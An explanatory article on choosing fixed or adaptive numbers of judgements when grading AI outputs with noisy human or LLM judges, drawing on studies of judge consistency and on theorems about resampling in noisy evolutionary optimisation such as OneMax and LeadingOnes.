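# How many judgements per output? Fixed and adaptive sample sizes when AI evaluation is noisy

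## Why evaluators ask for several judgements of the same output

Evaluators measure the quality of AI systems by grading their outputs. They can check arithmetic against an answer key, but someone has to read and judge a summary, an essay or a piece of advice. Since about 2023, a large language model has often done this instead of a person, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Both people and models may give the same output different marks on different occasions, so evaluators often collect several marks and average them or take a vote. How many they need depends on how much the marks vary and on what they want to find out.

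A model that grades one chatbot answer three times on a ten-point scale, with identical instructions, might return 7, 8 and 7, and three people reading the same answer might give it 6, 9 and 7. Such variation is common. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on the same material. One of their tests was MT-Bench, where the grader reads two chatbots' replies to the same questions and picks the better one or declares a tie. Their most consistent model on this test, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The human graders also disagreed with one another, scoring 0.478 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well short of the 0.8 that researchers usually want.

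An output is a single response, answer or piece of work to be graded. A judge is the person or model that grades it, and a human judge is also called a rater. A judgement is one score, label or preference from one judge on one occasion. The sample size, *m*, is the number of judgements an evaluator collects for one output. The model in the example above gave three judgements, so *m* = 3.

Setting a model judge's temperature to zero reduces the variation in its verdicts but does not eliminate it. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always pick the likeliest next word. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeatedly gave the same 29 pairs of answers to two OpenAI models. At the default temperature, about 14% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for one model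 and 7.9% for the other. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that two temperature-zero runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of comparisons in one benchmark, compared with 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The suspected cause is the way servers process many requests together, which changes tiny rounding errors from one run to the next. Evaluators who know this still repeat the grading at temperature zero. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on AI-written weather reports, used three complete scoring passes per judge at that setting and reported the mean.

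A repeatable verdict isn't necessarily a better one, either. When Haldar and Hockenmaier used Qwen 3 to judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, it scored an average of 79.4% on a single run and 79.2% with randomness turned off. A majority vote over three ordinary runs scored 80.6%. The gain is small, but it appeared for all three models they tested.

### Quality, bias and random error

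A simple model of a judgement separates what repetition can fix from what it can't. Write the *j*-th judgement of an output as

$$y_j = q + b + e_j$$

Here $q$ is the output's true quality, and the bias $b$ is the difference between the judge's long-run average and $q$. The random error $e_j$ varies between judgements and averages zero in the long run. Its variance, $\sigma^2$, measures how widely repeated judgements spread around their average, and its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma$, expresses that spread in points on the grading scale.

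Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, use this model without the middle term, so a score is true quality plus noise that averages zero. This suits their problem, which is to estimate a judge's average score from few judgements, but it assumes that the average itself is correct. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends explicit statistical models of this general kind for AI benchmarks, partly because they let evaluators split the variation in results into its sources.

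Now average *m* judgements. Quality and bias are the same in every one, so they pass through unchanged, and only the errors shrink:

$$\bar{y} = q + b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_m}{m}$$

If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of *m* errors has variance $m\sigma^2$. Dividing a quantity by *m* divides its variance by $m^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/m$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the average of *m* judgements and the average the judge would reach after endless repetition:

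$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so halving it takes four times as many. A realistic value for $\sigma$ is about 0.60, the standard deviation in Yagubyan's experiment across 50 scorings of each answer on a ten-point scale.

| Judgements (*m*) | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | ±1.2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | ±0.6 |
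| 16 | 0.15 | ±0.3 |
| 64 | 0.075 | ±0.15 |

With a margin of ±1.2, one score of 8 is hard to tell from a 7 or a 9. A second judgement reduces the standard error by 0.18, but the seventeenth reduces it by less than 0.005. Saha and colleagues put the cost of a judgement at $5 for a human and a cent or less for a model, so judging 10,000 outputs once costs $50,000 with people and at most $100 with a model. Halving the error takes four judgements per output, which raises the cost to $200,000 with people and at most $400 with a model. This difference partly explains why repeated grading is more common with models.

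Increasing *m* does not reduce a judge's bias. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, score 300 responses three times each on a 100-point scale. The model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores averaged 23 points above the mean of nine human raters. Averaging over more runs would have left that gap about the same.

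What counts as bias depends, though, on what the evaluator repeats. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that 12 model judges differed in severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same set of Brazilian exam essays. If an evaluator runs one of those models five times, all of its harshness or leniency remains in the average. Picking five of the 12 at random instead turns much of the difference between models into random error. This makes $\sigma$ larger, but averaging reduces this error, leaving only the bias of the panel as a whole in the long run. The two procedures therefore converge on different average scores, although both can be described as "five judgements per output".

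### Taking a vote

Many judgements are verdicts rather than scores: correct or incorrect, answer A or answer B. The natural summary is then a majority vote, and the basic result about majority votes is from 1785. The Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of them right. In the modern statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, each voter is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. For an odd number *m* of judges that chance is

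$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

where each term is the probability that exactly *k* of the *m* judges are right. Judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time in threes, 92% in elevens and 98% in twenty-fives. Weaker judges get there more slowly. At 60% each, eleven of them reach only 75%, and it takes about a hundred to reach 98%.

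Each judge is independently correct with probability $p$, which is slightly above one half. As the number of judges grows, the share of correct judgements settles near $p$, so the majority ends up correct.

Judges who never confer may still not be independent, because those who read the same misleading passage or learned from the same data tend to err on the same cases. Such shared errors are common among models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than independence would predict. Voting can still help when judges are only partly independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at city council meetings by three methods that all used the same underlying model. Between 24% and 30% of each method's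 errors were unique to that method, and the majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any of the three alone.

The other assumption is that each judge is right more than half the time. If judges are right exactly half the time, extra votes don't make the majority more accurate, and if they are right less often than that, extra votes make it less accurate. A judge who is reliable overall can still be wrong more than half the time on particular outputs.

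### Three goals with different sample sizes

An evaluator might want to know how good one output is, which of two outputs is better, or which of two systems is better across many outputs. A judge with a given $\sigma$ can be too noisy for one of these purposes and adequate for another.

Scoring one output is the case in the table above. The evaluator picks a tolerable margin and reads off *m*.

The number of scores needed to choose between two outputs depends on how far apart they are. If the judge scores each one *m* times, the gap between the two averages has standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$, since both averages contribute error. Two outputs three points apart need one score each. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and the average gap was 0.36 points for one judge and 0.19 for the other. Taking $\sigma$ as 0.60 throughout, the judge must score each output 23 times for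 a gap of 0.36 to reach two standard errors, and 80 times for a gap of 0.19.

The evaluator can also skip the scores and ask directly which answer is better. In the same experiment, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and matching it 95% of the time took a vote of 11. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, and more runs of the same judge can't show whether that verdict is correct.

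Judge noise matters much less when ranking two systems, because the random errors average out across outputs as well as within them. With *N* outputs and *m* judgements of each, judge noise adds a standard error of only $\sigma/\sqrt{Nm}$ to a system's average. For 500 outputs judged once, with $\sigma$ again 0.60, that is under 0.03 points. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, had a model judge re-score 9,045 answers from each of three systems five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers received different scores on different runs, yet no system's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two systems were about 0.027 apart, so one judgement per answer was easily enough to rank the three.

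Ayyagari's results broadly support the same conclusion. Over ten complete re-runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro always put the same systems in its top three and top five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a noisier judge, and on one benchmark its top three differed in about half of the pairs of runs. On that benchmark, which has 500 prompts, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking of ten systems were too close to call. A perfectly repeatable judge would have left just as many unresolved, because the main uncertainty came from which prompts were in the benchmark.

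### Searching with noisy measurements

Sometimes the second goal, choosing between outputs, is part of a loop in which each choice affects the next. A program may write several versions of something, have a judge score them, and carry the best one forward. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examined a loop of this kind, in which a system made eight successive attempts at transcribing a table. When the judge scored the same attempts three times, the top-scoring attempt, or the set of attempts tied for top, was the same each time for only 41% of the tables.

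The theory of such loops predates language models and belongs to evolutionary optimisation, a family of methods that improve a candidate solution by making random changes and keeping those that seem to help. Fitness measures how good a candidate is, and the measurement is often noisy. For instance, a neural-network design scores differently depending on the random weights it starts training from. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, write a noisy fitness value as true fitness plus an error that averages zero. This is the model of a judgement above, without the bias. They treat systematic error separately, as something that repeated measurement cannot reduce.

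The simplest such search, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps a single candidate, a string of *n* zeros and ones. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, analyse it in this form:

1. Copy the current string, flipping each digit with probability 1/*n*, so that on average one digit changes.
2. Measure the fitness of both the old string and the new one, each with some error.
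3. Keep the new string if its measurement is at least as high as the old one's. Otherwise keep the old string.
4. Go back to the first step.

The search measures the old string again every round, so one lucky reading cannot keep it in the search for long. But an unlucky pair of readings can make the search discard the better string. The standard remedy is resampling, which means measuring each string *m* times and comparing the averages. This divides the variance of the noise by *m*, but each round then takes 2*m* measurements instead of two.

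Under fixed sampling, the experimenter chooses in advance one number of measurements, *m*, to use for every candidate. Under adaptive sampling, the experimenter uses the measurements already taken to decide how many more to take, and where. Jin and Branke say that Aizawa and Wah were probably the first to propose adapting *m*, either by raising it as the search goes on or by taking more measurements of candidates whose readings vary more. Another popular rule for comparing two candidates is to take a few measurements of each, then add more until the difference between them is clear. The equivalent in grading would be to ask for a third judgement only when the first two disagree.

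The theorems in this field concern artificial problems, so any lesson for grading is an inference. It is worth drawing because one result conflicts with the square-root rule, which suggests that the only drawback of a large *m* is the extra judgements it requires. Qian and colleagues proved that, on one artificial problem, increasing *m* at first makes the search succeed, but increasing it further makes the search fail.

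## When a larger sample helps and then harms

Theorists study noisy search on artificial problems whose best answer they already know, so they can prove how long a search takes to find it. The simplest is OneMax, where a string of *n* zeros and ones scores a point for each 1, so the best string is all 1s. A common form of noise, called one-bit noise, flips one randomly chosen digit with probability *p* before a measurement. The flip affects the measured score but doesn't change the string itself. At *p* = 1, every measurement scores a version of the string with one wrong digit.

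The running time is the average number of measurements the search makes before it first holds the best string. Theorists mainly ask how this number grows with the string's length, *n*. A polynomial running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, while an exponential one doubles with every few digits added to the string. For a string of 100 digits, $n^2$ is 10,000, but $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

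### Noise that averaging removes

*On the effectiveness of sampling for evolutionary optimization in noisy environments* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2016) proves that the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes exponential time on OneMax with *p* = 1 if it measures each string once or twice. With three measurements per string, it needs only on the order of $n \log n$ rounds.

For example, when a 50-digit string has a single 0 left, a search that changes one digit at a time proposes a worse string, with two 0s, 49 times as often as the perfect one. To improve the string more often than it makes it worse, the search must accept the worse string in fewer than about 2% of comparisons. With one measurement of each string, it accepts the worse one 3.9% of the time. With two, the rate rises to 7.5%, because one lucky measurement out of two can produce a tie, and the search accepts ties. With three, the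 rate falls to 0.4%.

Further measurements mostly add running time. When Qian and colleagues ran the search on strings of 40, 50 and 60 digits, with *m* from 1 to 30, the average running time dropped suddenly at *m* = 3 and then rose linearly. It rose because each round took 2*m* measurements and the number of rounds had stopped falling.

Other noise probabilities need a different proof. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2017), in *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes*, showed that $m = 4n^3$ gives a polynomial running time on OneMax whatever the value of *p*. Any larger *m* that is a power of *n* also works, because the search is even less likely to accept a worse string. The noise changes the average scores but keeps them in the right order. For ten digits and *p* = 1, the perfect string always scores 9, and a string with one 0 averages 8.2.

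Resampling also works when the noise is added to the score and averages zero. *Analysis of runtime of optimization algorithms for noisy functions over discrete codomains* (Akimoto, Astete-Morales and Teytaud, 2015) considers problems whose true scores take separate values, such as whole numbers, so that enough repeats recover the exact score with high probability. The repeats multiply the noise-free running time by only a logarithmic factor if the noise is normally distributed, but the total running time can grow to the square of the noise-free time if the noise is known only to have finite variance.

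### Accuracy that costs too much

Even when every extra measurement makes the comparisons more accurate, it may not be worth buying. Liu, Fairbank and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem*, calculated this trade-off for a search that changes exactly one digit per round. Their noise was normal with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the true difference between the two strings in each comparison. For a ten-digit string that starts as all 0s, their formulas give these results:

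| Measurements per string | Correct comparisons | Expected measurements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 206 |
| 2 | 84% | 239 |
| 3 | 89% | 276 |
| 5 | 94% | 362 |
| 10 | 99% | 612 |

With ten measurements per string, the search makes almost no mistakes and finishes in about 31 rounds instead of 103. But each round takes ten times as many measurements, so the total nearly triples. The search that uses the fewest measurements on this problem gets about a quarter of its comparisons wrong.

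Liu and colleagues found that the best number of measurements grows with the length of the string. When a 1,000-digit string has one 0 left, 999 of the 1,000 possible single-digit changes are harmful, and a search that accepts even 1% of them will make more harmful changes than helpful ones. In one set of their experiments, searches that measured each 1,000-digit string five or fewer times had not finished after 10 million measurements. The effect of length also helps explain an earlier disagreement. In 2014, several of the researchers behind the 2016 OneMax proofs concluded, partly from tests on ten-digit strings, that resampling did not help on OneMax with normal noise, but they later withdrew that conclusion.

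A fixed budget forces the same trade-off, between the accuracy of each step and the number of steps. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) calculates the number of rounds for searches that compare several candidates per round. With a budget of *B* measurements, λ candidates per round and *k* measurements of each candidate, the search completes about $B/(k\lambda)$ rounds. With ten candidates per round, a budget of 10,000 measurements allows 1,000 rounds if each candidate is measured once, but only 100 if each is measured ten times.

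### LeadingOnes, where the order reverses

If we don't count the measurements a search uses, taking more of them does no harm on any of these problems, but it can on LeadingOnes. LeadingOnes gives a string one point for each 1 before its first 0, so 1110111111 scores 3 and 1111111110 scores 9. The best string is again all 1s.

Theorem 5 in the 2018 paper by Qian and colleagues covers the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm on LeadingOnes under one-bit noise with *p* = 1. The algorithm's expected running time is exponential when it measures each string once, polynomial when it takes $m = 4n^4 \log n / 15$ measurements per string, and exponential again for any *m* of $n^5$ or more. The first two results come from earlier work, and the third was new.

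The cause is visible in a string of ten digits. If the noise flips one of the first nine digits, the perfect string and 1111111110 get the same reading, somewhere from 0 to 8. If it flips the tenth, the perfect string reads 9 and the flawed one reads 10. The noise can only damage the perfect string, but one time in ten it repairs the flawed one. The perfect string therefore has an expected reading of

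$$\frac{0+1+\dots+8+9}{10} = 4.5$$

and the flawed one has

$$\frac{0+1+\dots+8+10}{10} = 4.6$$

Lower down, the order is correct. For strings that begin with a run of 1s and have only 0s after it, the expected readings are:

| Leading 1s | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reading | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The last step is a reversed comparison: a pair in which the worse option has the higher expected score. What averaging does to any pair depends on δ, the expected score of the better option minus that of the worse one. If *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between single readings, then for large *m*

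$$P(\text{better option wins}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{m}}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When δ is positive, more measurements push the probability towards 1. When δ is negative, they push it towards 0. For the last step on the ten-digit string, δ is −0.1 and *s* is about 4.2, so noise hides the reversal until *m* is large.

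The next table gives the chance that the search accepts an improvement at three stages of the climb. The last two sample sizes come from the theorem's two formulas at *n* = 10.

| *m* | From 5 to 6 leading 1s | From 7 to 8 | From 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 57% | 54% |
| 100 | 91% | 70% | 41% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 23% |
| 6,140 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under one in a trillion |

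With one measurement, the search would readily accept the perfect string, but on a long string it rarely gets close because it keeps accepting worse strings. At *m* = 6,140, it reliably reaches nine leading 1s and mostly stays there. It proposes the perfect string about once every 26 rounds and accepts it 3% of the time, so it succeeds after roughly 850 rounds. At *m* = 100,000, it reaches nine leading 1s just as reliably, but the last step takes more than a trillion rounds.

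The general proof follows the same lines. At the moderate sample size, a search within three points of the top accepts the perfect string with probability at least $1/n^2$, so the number of tries needed is only a power of *n*. At a sample size of $n^5$ or more, the two strings with a single 0 in the last or second-to-last place become traps. The search has a probability of at least about $1/(n+1)$ of reaching one of them before the perfect string. Once there, it accepts any given string outside the pair with probability at most $e^{-n/2}$. Some runs may avoid the traps and finish quickly, but the trapped runs take so long that the average running time is exponential.

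The reversal occurs only under very heavy noise. For ten digits, *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Below that, enough readings are undisturbed that the perfect string still scores highest on average. The reversal does not occur under a related kind of noise, which occurs with probability *p* and then flips each digit independently with probability 1/*n*. Under this noise, the perfect string scores at least a sixth of a point more on average than any other string, and Qian and colleagues proved in 2017 that $m = 144n^6$ gives a polynomial running time for every *p*.

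Part of the difficulty on LeadingOnes is also caused by measuring the old string again every round. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed a search that measures each string once and keeps that score until it replaces the string. For a version that changes one digit per round, they proved that the search needs at most about $6n^2$ rounds when one-bit noise affects half of all measurements. The standard search, which remeasures the old string, takes more than polynomial time at far lower noise rates. A lucky score is less of an obstacle than theorists had feared, because the search can still find a string whose true score is that high. But their bound becomes infinite at *p* = 1, so it does not show that keeping old scores would make the search in Theorem 5 efficient.

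### A limit that cheaper measurements would not remove

So there are two separate reasons to stop at a moderate *m*. On OneMax, the reason is that measurements use resources, and the best *m* would rise if each one used less. On LeadingOnes with *p* = 1, increasing *m* would eventually do harm even if measurements used no resources, because past some point each extra one makes the search more likely to choose the wrong answer.

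The averages still settle at the usual square-root rate, but on values in the wrong order. Under one-bit noise, the bias *b* defined earlier depends on the string. It lowers the perfect string's expected score by 5.5 points, from 10 to 4.5, and the flawed string's by 4.4, from 9 to 4.6. The difference of 1.1 is larger than the true gap of 1, so the order reverses. An equal bias on both strings would cancel out. The usual case for averaging depends on noise that averages zero, or at least leaves the order of expected scores intact, and neither is true here.

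Averaging also relies on the noise having a finite mean. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (Morinaga and Akimoto, 2024) examines noise with outliers so extreme that the mean isn't finite. For Cauchy noise, a well-known example, the average of 100 readings ranks two candidates no better than a single reading does. With still heavier outliers, the average gets worse as *m* grows, and for one such distribution the average of ten readings is ten times as widely spread as one reading. Grades on a bounded scale always have a finite mean, so they can't behave this way. Their ranking can still be reversed, as it is on LeadingOnes, where readings always stay between 0 and *n*.

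One remedy for outliers is to take the median, the middle reading, instead of the mean. Doerr and Sutton (2019), in *When resampling to cope with noise, use median, not mean*, identified two settings in which averaging fails even with larger samples, but the median works with a number of readings that grows only logarithmically with the problem size. The median would not solve the ten-digit example. Half of all readings in that example come from a flip in the first five digits, so every string with at least five leading 1s has the same median, 4.5. This removes the reversal at the top, but also the differences that guide the search there. Bian, Qian and Yu (2019), in *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization*, constructed one kind of noise on which only the median works and another on which only the mean does.

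### What carries over to grading

The theorem's sample sizes are not a guide to how many judgements to collect. The theorem describes how running time grows as strings get longer, and at *n* = 10 its sample sizes are already 6,140 and 100,000 measurements per string, though there are only 1,024 possible strings. Polynomial running time isn't necessarily fast, either. For the moderate sample size, the proof gives an upper bound on the total number of measurements on the order of $n^{12} \log n$.

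The reversed comparison may carry over to AI judges, although this is an inference from an artificial problem. Suppose a judge gives the better of two answers an average score of 7.4 and the worse one 7.6, perhaps because the worse one is longer. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.60, as in Yagubyan's experiment, comparing one score per answer picks the better answer 41% of the time. Comparing averages of 25 scores picks it 12% of the time, and comparing averages of 100 picks it 1% of the time. Majority votes by language models also become less accurate as votes are added on questions that the models usually get wrong.

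A moderate *m* worked on LeadingOnes because the search proposed the perfect string repeatedly, and the string had to win only once. An evaluator who compares two answers a single time has no second chance. On a reversed comparison, a small sample is therefore less likely than a large one to pick the worse answer, but it still does so more often than not. The large sample is also more misleading, because with 100 scores of each answer the expected gap of 0.2 points is more than two standard errors, and the evaluator would probably treat the comparison as settled.

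## Noise that no fixed sample size overcomes, and an adaptive rule that does

On LeadingOnes, a moderate sample size worked although small and very large ones failed, but under some kinds of noise no fixed sample size works. In the same 2018 paper, Qian and colleagues constructed three such kinds of noise for OneMax, where a string's true score is its number of 1s, and proved that the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes exponential time under each, whatever the fixed sample size. They also showed that varying the number of measurements from one comparison to the next solves one of the three problems, which was the first theoretical support for adaptive sampling.

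### Readings that all have the same average

For a string of $n$ digits, symmetric noise returns the true score *f* half the time and $2n - f$ the other half. With ten digits, a string with one 0 gets a reading of 9 or 11, and a string with four 0s gets 6 or 14. The perfect string always gets 10. The expected reading is therefore 10 for every string, so comparing averages can't show which string is better.

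When two strings have *i* and *i* + 1 zeros, the difference between their readings is $-2i-1$, $-1$, $1$ or $2i+1$, each with probability one quarter. This distribution is symmetric around zero, and so is the average of *m* such differences. The worse string therefore appears at least as good as the better one with probability at least one half, however many measurements the search takes of each.

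A search that accepts changes by coin flip loses ground near the optimum, because most of the changes it proposes there are harmful. Suppose a 100-digit string has five 0s left. Even if the search accepted every improvement, it would gain at most 0.05 correct digits per round on average. But in about 35% of rounds it proposes a string with exactly one extra 0, and it accepts at least half of those, so it loses at least 0.17 correct digits per round on average. This backward drift makes the running time exponential for every *m* (Theorem 6).

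Averaging the readings discards the information they contain about the true score. Each reading of a string with *i* zeros is either *n* + *i* or *n* − *i*, so the spread of the readings shows how many zeros the string has. The lowest of ten readings equals the true score 99.9% of the time. The median doesn't help, because it is as likely to be the high value as the low one.

A search that keeps several strings at once can exploit those low readings. The (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of μ strings. In each round it makes a changed copy of one of them, measures every string once and discards the one with the lowest reading. Suppose the best string has two 0s among its ten digits, so it reads 8 or 12. A string with three 0s reads 7 or 13, and 7 is lower than either reading of the best string. The search can therefore lose its best string only if every worse string reads high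 in the same round.

Each worse string gets a high reading with probability one half, so every string added to the population halves the risk of losing the best one. Theorem 7 uses a population of $\mu = 3\log n$ strings, with logarithms to base 2. For 100 digits that is about 20 strings, and the search loses a unique best string at most once in about 500,000 rounds. The search takes on the order of $n\log^3 n$ measurements, because it runs for about $n\log^2 n$ rounds with about $3\log n$ measurements each. If the population size stays constant as the strings get longer, the search still takes exponential time (Theorem 8).

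Reverse noise returns $f$ or $-f$ with equal probability, so every string averages zero and resampling fails for the same reason. The highest readings are still reliable, and the search can use them by keeping an offspring population. In each round it makes $8\log n$ randomly mutated copies of its current string and moves to the top-scoring copy if that copy reads at least as high as the current string. More than a third of the copies are identical to the original. The search moves to a worse string only if the noise reverses the scores of the current string and every copy at least as good. This takes on the order of $n\log^2 n$ measurements.

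How well each remedy works depends on the shape of the noise. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, call the symmetric model "quite artificial" and doubt that results for it extend to more common kinds of noise. Under strong normally distributed noise on OneMax, the comparison is reversed. Resampling takes polynomial time, while a parent population that grows with the length of the string takes longer than any polynomial.

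### Two stretches that need opposite sample sizes

The third construction, segmented noise, defeats resampling and both kinds of population. It treats a string differently depending on how many 0s remain. For 1,000 digits, a string with *k* zeros gives these readings (the segment names are added here for convenience):

| Segment | Zeros left | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | More than 20 | $1{,}000 - k$, always |
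| Coin-flip | 11 to 20 | $1{,}000 - k$ (50.1%) or $3{,}000 + k$ (49.9%) |
| Spike | 6 to 10 | $4{,}000 \times (1{,}000 - k)$ (99.9%) or $(2{,}000 + k)^3$ (0.1%) |
| Final | 0 to 5 | $10^{12} \times (1{,}000 - k)$ (20%) or just below $-10^{12}$ (80%) |

For a string of length *n*, the boundaries lie at *n*/50, *n*/100 and *n*/200 zeros. A search starts from a random string with about half its digits wrong, so it has to cross every segment to reach the perfect string.

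In the coin-flip segment, the better string has the higher expected reading, but only just. The expected reading works out as

$$\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac1n\right)(n-k) + \left(\tfrac12-\tfrac1n\right)(3n+k) = 2n - 2 - \frac{2k}{n}$$

so removing one 0 raises it by 2/*n*. For 1,000 digits that is 0.002 points, while a single reading has a standard deviation of about 1,000. Only an enormous sample can detect the difference.

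In the spike segment, a single measurement already works very well. A string with eight 0s usually reads 3,968,000 and a worse one with nine usually reads 3,964,000. One measurement of each therefore ranks them correctly unless the worse string gives its rare reading of about 8.1 billion, which happens once in 1,000 measurements. But these rare readings are so large that they dominate the average, and they are larger for worse strings. The expected readings are about 12,060,400 for eight 0s and 12,068,500 for nine, so the comparison is reversed, and a larger sample makes the search more likely to choose the worse string.

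The table shows the chance that the search accepts an improvement in each of these two segments.

| *m* | Coin-flip segment, 15 to 14 zeros | Spike segment, 9 to 8 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 48% |
| 2.5 billion | 53% | 13% |
| 2.4 trillion | 98% | effectively 0 |

When a search that changes one digit at a time has nine 0s left, it proposes a worse string about 110 times as often as a better one. It therefore makes progress only if it accepts fewer than about 1% of the worse strings, which limits *m*, the number of measurements per string, to about nine. With fifteen 0s left, the search needs about 2.4 trillion measurements per string, so no value of *m* meets both requirements.

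The general proof (Theorem 12) divides the possible sample sizes at $n^4/400$, which is 2.5 billion for 1,000 digits. With that many measurements or fewer, the search accepts a string with one extra 0 at least 7% of the time in the coin-flip segment. That is enough to push the search back because it proposes so many such strings. With more measurements, it accepts such a string at least 90% of the time in the spike segment. In both cases the search takes exponential time to get through the segment.

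Populations fail too, even if their size grows as any fixed power of *n*. An offspring population gets stuck in the coin-flip segment (Theorem 14). About half of the copies there get a reading of $3{,}000 + k$, which rises with the number of 0s, so the top-scoring copy tends to be a bad one. The search can make progress only if the current string and every copy that is no better than it get their low readings in the same round, which becomes less likely as the number of copies grows.

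A parent population fails in the final segment (Theorem 13). Four in five readings there fall within one point of each other, just below $-n^4$, so which is lowest is random. In each round, the search therefore discards a given good string with probability at least $0.8/(\mu+1)$ and copies it exactly with probability of only about $0.37/\mu$. Both probabilities shrink at the same rate as the population grows, so good strings disappear faster than they multiply at any population size. But under symmetric noise, each extra string halved the risk.

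### An adaptive rule that measures less where the average misleads

Qian and colleagues' adaptive rule compares two strings as follows:

1. Measure each string once.
2. If the two readings differ by at least $3n$ but by less than $n^4$, accept the result.
3. Otherwise, measure each string $n^5$ times and compare the averages.

For 1,000 digits, the thresholds are 3,000 and $10^{12}$, and the large sample is $10^{15}$ measurements per string. Two readings in the coin-flip segment never differ by more than 2,040, so the rule always calls for the large sample there. With that many measurements, the expected gap of 0.002 is more than 40 standard errors, so the search almost never gets the comparison wrong.

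In the spike segment, the readings of two strings with different numbers of 0s differ by at least 4,000 points. If one string gives its rare reading, the difference is about 8 billion. Both differences lie between the thresholds, so the rule accepts the single comparison, which is right 99.9% of the time. In the final segment, two low readings differ by less than one point, and any other pair differs by $10^{12}$ or more. These differences fall outside the thresholds, so the rule takes the large sample, whose average is reliable because the better string has the higher expected reading there.

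Theorem 15 proves that the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm with this rule solves the problem in polynomial time. The rule wastes measurements in the exact segment, where two readings always differ by less than 3,000, so it takes $10^{15}$ measurements of each string when one would settle the comparison. It succeeds because it stops after one measurement in the spike segment, where a precise average would give the wrong comparison.

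Most adaptive rules lack this feature. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap* is typical of the field, and the rules it lists include one that measures each candidate until the standard error of its average is small enough. After one of the enormous readings in the spike segment, such a rule keeps measuring, and the average moves towards the misleading value.

*Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) also surveys a rule that takes more measurements as the search nears its goal. On segmented noise, this rule would measure more in the spike segment than in the coin-flip segment, but the problem requires the opposite.

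The tailored rule avoids these mistakes only because its designers knew the noise. For 1,000 digits, its lower threshold must be above 2,040 and at most 4,000. At 2,000, the rule would accept some coin flips as settled, and at 5,000 it would take $10^{15}$ measurements for one-digit differences in the spike segment and still get them wrong. These limits come from the formulas that define the noise, and a searcher with only the readings would have no obvious way to find them. In the abstract of the journal version, Qian and colleagues call the example artificial and the rule "tailored", and they leave testing the findings in natural situations to future work.

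### Whether the median would do instead

The median looks like a simpler remedy, since rare, enormous readings cause the reversal in the spike segment. Doerr and Sutton proved that logarithmic sample sizes suffice for the median when the noise is "ε-concentrated" for some constant ε. For whole-number scores, this means that the probability of a reading being at least half a point too high is at most $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$, and so is the probability of its being at least half a point too low. The median of a large enough sample then rounds to the true score.

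The median works in the coin-flip and spike segments. In the spike segment it ignores the rare readings and returns the usual ones, which are in the right order. In the coin-flip segment the low reading is correct and slightly more common than the high one, so the median settles on it with enough measurements. The margin is only 1/*n*, so this takes more than a logarithmic number. For 1,000 digits and fifteen 0s, the median needs about 1.2 million measurements per string, compared with 2.4 trillion for the mean. For a version of the problem without the final segment, Bian and colleagues proved that a median of $2n^3+1$ measurements gives a polynomial running time, while the mean takes exponential time at every sample size.

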